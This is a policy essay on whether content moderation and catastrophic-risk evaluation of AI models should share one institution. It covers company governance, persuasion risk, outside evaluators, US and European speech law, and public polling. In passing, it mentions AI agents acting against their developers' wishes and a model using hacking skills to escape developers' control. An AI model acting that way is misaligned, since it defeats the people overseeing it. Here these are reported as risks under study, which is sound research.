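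Risk evaluation also produces results much more slowly than content moderation. Participants in the trial spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory to produce one uncertain estimate. In the same number of hours, reviewers spending five minutes on each flagged conversation could decide about 270,000 cases. A manager defending a budget would find those decisions much easier to present than the single estimate, which is the danger the multitask model describes.

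Content moderation and catastrophic risk evaluation share three skills. Both jobs need people who can imagine how an attacker thinks. They also need precise written definitions, because classifiers and tests both depend on examples sorted into dangerous and harmless. Finally, both need machine-learning engineers, who can use many of the same examples to build a filter and to measure how often a model gives dangerous help.

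One manager can oversee both content moderation and catastrophic risk evaluation. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), Johannes Heidecke, who ran safety systems at OpenAI from 2024, was responsible for aligning models, for reward systems that score a model's answers against written rules during training, and for tests of dangerous capabilities. Writing rules for a model's answers is close to content moderation, so his job combined part of moderation with evaluation. Managing both kinds of work is much less demanding than having the same staff review accounts and design virology tests.

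### Who decides at the five companies

OpenAI has the most detailed public rules on who has authority. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the test results and safeguards, then recommends whether to release a model. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and can do so without waiting for the group's recommendation. They also control the framework's funding and appoint the group's members for one-year terms. A board committee can review the release decision, and the board can reverse it. The rules for ordinary use are in other documents, mainly the usage policies and the Model Spec, which describes how models should behave.

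In July 2026, Stan reported that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested for catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that both sides agree separate leads now handle biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says that these leads and the lead for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The dispute is largely about whether that still amounts to a team. Constantin worried that no single team now sees all the risks together. The Safety Advisory Group is supposed to, but its members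 are company leaders with other jobs, and some dangers, such as a model that uses hacking skills to escape its developers' control, don't fit within any one lead's area.

A test result can also delay a product, as happened that summer. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra. It paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the "critical" threshold and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release.

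The evaluators' finding clearly influenced the new measures, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the embarrassing Hugging Face break-in a few weeks earlier. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the break-in. The company was also rewriting the framework just as its models reached the framework's highest thresholds. There may be good technical reasons for the rewrite, since most of the document dates from 2023. But outsiders have little protection if a company can change the limits it has to obey.

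Google's framework is less clear about who decides. A model that reaches one of its thresholds can go on sale only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. The framework does not name that function, so readers cannot tell whether the people who accept the risk are also responsible for the product's launch. Google handles harms below the catastrophic level through separate responsibility practices, so it has two sets of rules, as OpenAI does, though some safeguards serve both.

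The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. For each model, the company publishes its results on everyday and catastrophic harms in the same document. OpenAI produces one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and acknowledges that this pair parallels Anthropic's.

Meta moderates far more content than the other companies because it owns Facebook and Instagram. Most of that work concerns what people post, so it is less useful to evaluators than a chatbot company's records of what people ask a model to do. Meta also has a framework for catastrophic risks, which OpenAI says influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

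At xAI, the question of whether to combine or separate content moderation and catastrophic risk evaluation hardly arose. If Grok's safety team was as small as the internal documents suggest, it could not have covered both image abuse and virology, however xAI organised it.

### Persuasion moves between the jobs

Companies have found persuasion the hardest risk to place. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. In April 2025 the company dropped persuasion from the framework, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

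Under its new framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The path to the harm must be plausible, the ability behind it must be measurable, and the damage must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not qualify and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI said in its announcement that it would rely instead on the Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

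In effect, OpenAI moved persuasion from its evaluators to its moderators. It said it would keep studying how persuasive its models are, but the results no longer count towards release decisions under the framework. Investigators can find an influence campaign once it is running and close its accounts, but they cannot tell the company before launch that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one.

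The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that dropping persuasion from the framework was the big change he was "definitely not okay with". He pointed out that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks that need more study, and that similar frameworks at other companies also left it out. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter.

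Google did the opposite five months later. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In the design that Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to an AI instructed to manipulate them, an AI without such explicit instructions, or material involving no AI. They then measure attitudes again and observe what people do.

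Google released the April 2026 version of its framework without a press release, as frontierrisk notes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. In it, Google calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. Google also accepts that manipulation causes harm more slowly than other threats and that society can defend itself. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its list for a similar reason, whereas Google kept the threshold and argued against very costly security. Google's approach seems the better response to uncertainty, because a company that keeps measuring can still change its mind.

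OpenAI has since brought persuasion partly back into its risk frameworks. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to meet Californian and European legal requirements. This framework covers harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the EU code of practice requires companies to address. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's main document for the most serious risks. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on simulated influence campaigns and published the results with the model. Companies with similar products have thus treated persuasion quite differently, and their own preferences seem to have mattered as much as any fact about it.

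### What use teaches the testers

The main argument inside companies for combining content moderation with catastrophic risk evaluation is that abuse found while models are in use should inform the next test. Google's framework lets staff consider how often people have tried to misuse models of a given ability, and strengthen the safeguards if the attempts are frequent. Staff can also reopen an earlier risk assessment because of incidents after release. Evaluators who never saw the moderators' records would have to guess how often people attempt misuse and whether incidents justify a new assessment.

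OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. When staff tried it out, they saw kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests. This is good evidence for letting evaluators see how people use a model. It is weaker evidence for putting them together with moderators, because the model itself failed during internal use, without any customer breaking a rule.

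The distinction may matter less as companies monitor their models more like the way they monitor customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes close monitoring of models in internal use and further monitoring after release. Engineers who build software to detect suspicious customers may also be able to build it to detect suspicious AI agents. Combining the two functions looks useful for monitoring, though this requires shared tools more than shared management.

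Records of past abuse are an important guide to existing risks, but OpenAI's framework acknowledges that a company may also need safeguards against a harm that has never happened. A year of flagged conversations might contain thousands of scams and no serious attempt at a biological weapon. Evaluators who based their priorities on those records would focus on scams and neglect biological weapons.

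### What takes time from slow work

The argument for separating the jobs is that urgent work displaces slow work. Staff who have to respond to a lawsuit, a journalist's question or a wave of abusive images within a week, and who also have launch dates to meet, can nearly always put off a laboratory trial for another month.

Several people who have left OpenAI made similar complaints. Jan Leike, who co-led its team on the long-term control of AI, wrote on leaving in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, said in April 2025 that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because its new framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall to see the framework updated. According to Constantin, the company described the changes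 to the Preparedness team as streamlining before a share listing.

None of these departing staff blamed content moderation. Leike complained about products and Adler about weaker promises, and the 2026 reorganisation put safety teams under research, not under trust and safety. Heidecke left after that reorganisation, but the timing does not establish why. People who leave are also more likely to be unhappy than those who stay. Their testimony supports protecting evaluators from commercial pressure, but gives almost no direct support to the idea that it is moderators who take up evaluators' time.

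Moderators face the same pressure, since stricter filters annoy paying customers. If a company moved its evaluators out of the trust and safety team, the same chief executive would still choose between a launch and a delay. More useful protections would be a reserved budget for slow tests and a rule that the Safety Advisory Group must report before a release, ending the exception that now lets the chief executive go ahead without a report.

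### Evaluators from outside

Companies have also begun to separate evaluation by letting outsiders do some of it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments guard against blind spots and help people trust the company's results. The question is how much the outsiders may see and what they may publish.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it a version of the model without guardrails and access to the model's unedited reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. An evaluator might leave out information to get that approval.

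METR had more freedom in other projects. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk from models that automate AI research. It published both its original review and an updated one (METR, 2026), and expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its own report as they had discussed.

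On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

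This partial separation divides the right things. An evaluator with another employer does not have to answer users' complaints or meet a launch date, and can still see internal evidence that a distant government institute might have to request. The right to publish is a real improvement on the approval that METR needed in June. However, the companies still decide whether to release a model, and they have given this access voluntarily. A bank examiner, by contrast, works for the state and can use legal powers if the bank refuses access.

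Even with those powers, the supervisors of the Royal Bank of Scotland relied too heavily on the bank's assurances. Six people working every day among Anthropic's staff could come to share the staff's view of what is normal. People who can do this work are also scarce. METR takes part in both of the autumn arrangements, ran the pilot across four companies, and employs one of the senior researchers on the trial with 153 novices. Much of the outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies therefore now depends on one non-profit.

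## What courts and the public accept

Companies can hire outside evaluators and write their own speech rules without asking anyone, since a customer who objects can go elsewhere. A government that evaluates risks or moderates content is using public power, and people can fairly ask what entitles it to do so. The answer differs between the two jobs, which is one of the better arguments for separating them. Another comes from American case law, under which an agency that can punish a company has much less freedom to criticise what the company's products say. Polls provide little evidence either way, because pollsters have asked about each job but not about combining them.

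### Where each job gets its authority

Speech rules need to be public, and decisions made under them need to be open to appeal, so that people can contest moderators' many mistakes. The rules also need to be neutral between viewpoints, because officials have a stake in political arguments. A minister who can suppress criticism can protect his own job. Expertise doesn't replace these safeguards. A historian who knows more about Taiwan than any legislator still isn't entitled to decide what everyone else may say about it.

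Weapons testing depends much more on expertise than content moderation does. An official who reports that a model can help someone make anthrax is right or wrong regardless of what voters think. Since much of the evidence must stay secret, the public has to rely on people it cannot fully check. Governments usually deal with this by vetting staff, restricting access to the results and letting a few outsiders with security clearance inspect the work. Evaluators, unlike moderators, can be legitimate under such a system even if the public never reads their tests.

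### Would secrecy spread?

A joint agency might apply habits suited to weapons tests to decisions about speech. Suppose a chatbot refuses to discuss whether scientists engineered the Covid-19 virus. The agency might have asked for the refusal because a full answer would explain how to make a virus more infectious, or because it considers the theory misinformation. If the agency does both jobs and classifies its reasons, the user cannot tell which reason applied. Officials would also learn that they can defend a speech decision more easily by calling it a security decision.

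Secrecy affected a speech decision in 1979, when the US government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article for about six months, relying partly on secret evidence that the magazine's lawyers saw but its editors did not. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material. This happened without a combined institution. The secrecy came from the article's subject and would have arisen however the government was organised.

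Separate procedures may be enough to let one body keep some of its work secret and the rest open. The US patent office publishes most applications and lets inventors appeal when it rejects them, but it also keeps several thousand inventions secret on national security grounds. The secrecy has not obviously spread to ordinary patents. The law probably helps, because the patent office relies on defence agencies to judge which inventions are sensitive, and each secrecy order lapses after a year unless the government renews it. However, an official might have a much stronger motive to hide why a political post was taken down than a patent examiner has to hide an ordinary invention.

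An AI agency that did both jobs could copy these limits. Its moderators could be required to decide only on grounds they were willing to publish, and an outside judge with clearance could rule on any claim that the grounds had to stay secret. This would work well for most cases, which clearly belong to one procedure or the other. For the Covid question, someone would still have to choose the procedure, and it should not be the official who wants the answer blocked.

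### *Murthy v. Missouri*

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users accused dozens of federal officials and agencies, including CISA, of pressing platforms to suppress posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. An appeals court ordered officials not to coerce or "significantly encourage" platforms to suppress protected speech. The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three.

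The majority ruled only that the plaintiffs lacked standing, meaning a personal stake that a court could do something about. They had to show that a platform would probably soon restrict at least one of them because of something a government defendant did, and they failed to show this. Facebook had begun restricting the health activist Jill Hines before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Twitter had acted against Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, under its own rule against posting intimate images without consent.

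Alito (2024), dissenting in *Murthy v. Missouri*, wrote that if the lower courts had the facts right, this was one of the most important free speech cases in years. He thought Hines had shown enough to sue, and that the White House's pressure on Facebook had "all the hallmarks of coercion", according to the National Constitution Center. The majority did not decide whether the pressure was coercive, so the decision did not settle how far officials may go in encouraging a company to remove speech.

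The ruling did make quiet pressure hard to challenge. The plaintiffs lost even though a judge had given them extensive access to the government's records. Someone who suspected a combined agency of shaping a chatbot's answers might also find that the relevant records were classified. A chatbot's refusal in a private conversation also leaves less evidence than a deleted post.

The plaintiffs later got a settlement from the Trump administration, which shared their view of what Biden officials had done. The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana), which the parties signed in March 2026, bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from threatening to punish social media companies for leaving up protected speech. The ban lasts ten years, but it covers only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms, and not chatbots. Agencies may still give platforms information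 that "the companies are free to use as they wish". CISA said it was doing much the same when it forwarded posts, so even a settlement with its critics leaves room for some of that work.

The settlement also preserves the government's authority to investigate and prosecute threats to national security. An agency with both jobs would legitimately need such an exception for its weapons work, but would always be tempted to apply it too broadly.

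### *NRA v. Vullo*

A month before *Murthy*, the Supreme Court unanimously decided *NRA v. Vullo*, which matters more for an agency with power over companies. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she met executives from the insurance market Lloyd's. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

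The Court held that this account, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment, according to the opinion on FindLaw (2024). Officials may criticise the NRA as forcefully as they like, but they may not use their power over other companies to punish its advocacy. It did not matter whether Vullo's offer was a threat or a favour, or that the NRA's insurance programmes had broken state law. To tell persuasion from coercion, lower courts had looked at an official's tone and authority, whether the listener felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences. The justices accepted these factors as a guide.

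The case reached the justices before any trial, so they assumed the NRA's allegations were true and never found that Vullo had coerced anyone. Although the NRA had won an important principle, the appeals court dismissed its suit in 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The court decided that the law had not been clear enough in 2018 to make Vullo personally liable.

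Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cautioned that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment. Governments coerce people whenever they enforce a law. An agency that orders a company to repair a filter that blocks weapons instructions is coercing the company, but it isn't punishing a point of view.

### An agency with power and opinions

An agency that can block a model's release on security grounds takes a legal risk if it also comments on political bias. For example, one of its officials might tell a company, in the same meeting, that its model's hacking scores are borderline and that its chatbot is unfair to the president. Even without a threat, a sensible company would change the chatbot. Under *Vullo*, the agency's power over the release makes it easier for a court to find coercion. Stronger testing powers therefore leave the agency less room to comment on speech. A body without those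 powers could make the same criticism at much lower legal risk.

Splitting the agency would not remove the risk. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that sent a book distributor lists of objectionable titles. The commission could not impose penalties, but it could recommend prosecutions, and the distributor knew this. Two AI agencies that coordinated in private could end up in a similar position, and voters would be unlikely to find out. The Daily Signal's *Guns, Germs, and Speech* quotes Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion in *Vullo*, where she wrote that the ballot box is "an especially poor check" when officials make threats behind closed doors.

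Neither decision addresses whether a chatbot's answers count as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to assume that they do. If other judges agree, an agency could regulate answers more freely, although users might still claim a right to receive them.

The legal position is much clearer for a company's own statements. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked that designation. According to the law firm Jones Walker, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its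 speech and had denied it a fair process, and either finding would have been enough to block the designation. MeriTalk reported that the department may still choose another supplier by lawful means.

The ruling may not be final. Axios expected the government to appeal, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also fighting a designation under a different law, which an appeals court had declined to suspend in April. But the ruling also shows that keeping moderation out of a security agency does not stop its leaders from punishing speech they dislike. The Defense Department doesn't moderate content, and it still punished a company for what it said.

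### The European test

Under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, a state may restrict speech if the restriction has a clear basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society. Legitimate aims include national security, preventing crime and protecting other people's rights. European judges decide whether a restriction is necessary largely by asking whether it is proportionate to its aim. The European Commission must meet a similar test under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

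A ban on chatbots explaining how to make nerve agents would probably pass if the rule was published and the filter was narrow. A ban on all questions about chemistry would be disproportionate. A secret instruction to avoid a political subject would fail at the first step, however good its purpose, because nobody could know what the rule was. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey on similar grounds. A Turkish court, trying to block one website, had blocked all of Google Sites, including an academic's unrelated pages, and no law clearly allowed such a wide block.

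Under this test, governments have more room to restrict harmful speech than under American law, but they must justify each restriction. The test doesn't require separate institutions, so the Commission can both enforce platform rules and evaluate models as long as each decision passes on its own. But restrictions on speech need a clear legal basis, which is hard to square with secret criteria, so European law already pushes a combined institution towards separate procedures for the two jobs.

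### Who judges what a chatbot says

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. Guidance issued by the White House budget office in December requires agencies to write the principles into contracts. Companies must supply documents such as usage policies and give users a way to report bad answers.

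The order applies only to models the government buys, but it could affect other customers too, because a company may prefer to train one model for everyone. The agencies that buy the models must decide whether an answer about affirmative action is neutral, so the American AI testing institute does not have to. This protects the institute's evaluators, whether or not anyone intended it.

Republicans in Congress were meanwhile investigating pressure from other governments. In February 2025 Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed eight technology companies about foreign demands to restrict speech. In March he sent letters asking 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for any messages in which Biden officials had pushed them to censor AI. Because these were letters, the companies did not yet have to comply. Missouri had led the *Murthy* lawsuit against government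 pressure, but in July 2025 its attorney general demanded explanations from four companies over chatbots that had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism.

Democrats have made a similar complaint. Senator Ed Markey urged AI companies to resist Trump's order, which he saw as an attack on free expression. Republicans had said much the same about Biden's guidance on discriminatory outputs. Politicians in each party object when the other party judges what models say. A combined agency would put whoever wins the next election in charge of both those judgments and the weapons tests.

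### What surveys measure

In a poll of 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September 2026, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to say so.

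Many Americans also worry about the worst outcomes from AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". A person can be somewhat concerned about something very unlikely, so the 38% who were very concerned are a better measure of serious worry.

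Support for testing also depends on how pollsters ask. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that in June 2026, 89% of 1,690 adults supported independent review of powerful models before release, and 80% wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky one. Respondents judged each proposal on its own. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, voters had to choose between required and voluntary review, and 65% chose required while 22% chose voluntary. The institute advocates regulation, and a related question mentioned bioweapons and models evading human control, which may have raised support, but a three-to-one majority is still large.

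People are much less sure about moderation. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,123 adults in February and March 2025 for *Support dips for U.S. government, tech companies restricting false or violent online* (2025). It found that 51% thought the government should restrict false information online even if this limited freedom of information, and 60% thought technology companies should. Late that year, Change Research (2026) asked 1,991 adults whether the government should have a role in overseeing or regulating the major platforms, and 32% said yes while 56% were opposed. Pew's question named a harm, while the question about overseeing platforms may have made people think of whoever is in power.

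The table compares the parties and adds results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adults, and from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

| View | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
| AI's risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
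| The government has regulated AI too little | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | June 2026 | 56% | 49% |
| The government should restrict false information online | February–March 2025 | 58% | 43% |
| Technology companies should restrict false information online | February–March 2025 | 73% | 47% |
| Against government oversight of social media | November–December 2025 | 58% | 52% |

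Majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast and has too few rules, whereas most Republicans oppose government limits on false information. But the partisan gap over the pace of AI is 22 points, wider than the 15-point gap over limits on false information. These figures therefore only partly support the common assumption that AI risk unites the parties and speech divides them. None of these questions is about weapons testing itself, where the gap could be narrower or wider.

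Views on moderation also depend on who is president. The share of Democrats who supported government limits on false information fell from 70% in 2023, under Biden, to 58% in early 2025, under Trump. By the end of 2025, Democrats were more opposed than Republicans to government oversight of platforms, though this was a different survey question. An agency that sets speech rules can lose its supporters' trust after an election even if its rules stay the same.

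Acceptance of testing might be just as fragile. In the same October report, Ortutay and Sanders found that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Labow found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Voters in a Fox News poll were divided over who should oversee AI: 28% chose the industry, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, which could harden party positions.

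None of these surveys included a question on whether one institution should do both jobs. Gallup found that 80% of adults, including majorities in both parties, would keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if this slowed development. But "AI safety" can mean either job, so some respondents may have been thinking of bioweapons and others of offensive chatbots. In June, the AI Policy Institute (2026) asked a more precise question about letting government experts test models before release, specifying that the tests would focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. That question covered only evaluation.

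In *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation came closest to asking the public about joining the two functions. In July and August 2025 it asked 1,202 adults about AI programs that make important decisions, for example in hiring or health care. After reading arguments for and against, 79% wanted such programs to pass a single government test for illegal conduct, bias and security flaws, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats. People evidently don't mind one test covering both bias and security. But that resembles the British institute's original remit more than an agency that polices speech, and security flaws in hiring software are a very different risk from bioweapons. The sample also came from panels that anyone can join, a method Roser excluded as prone to bias.

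A pollster could test whether setting rules on misinformation would reduce public trust in a weapons-testing agency. The pollster would describe the same agency to two random halves of a sample, tell only one half that it also sets those rules, and compare how much each half trusts it. The poll would be worth repeating after a change of president.
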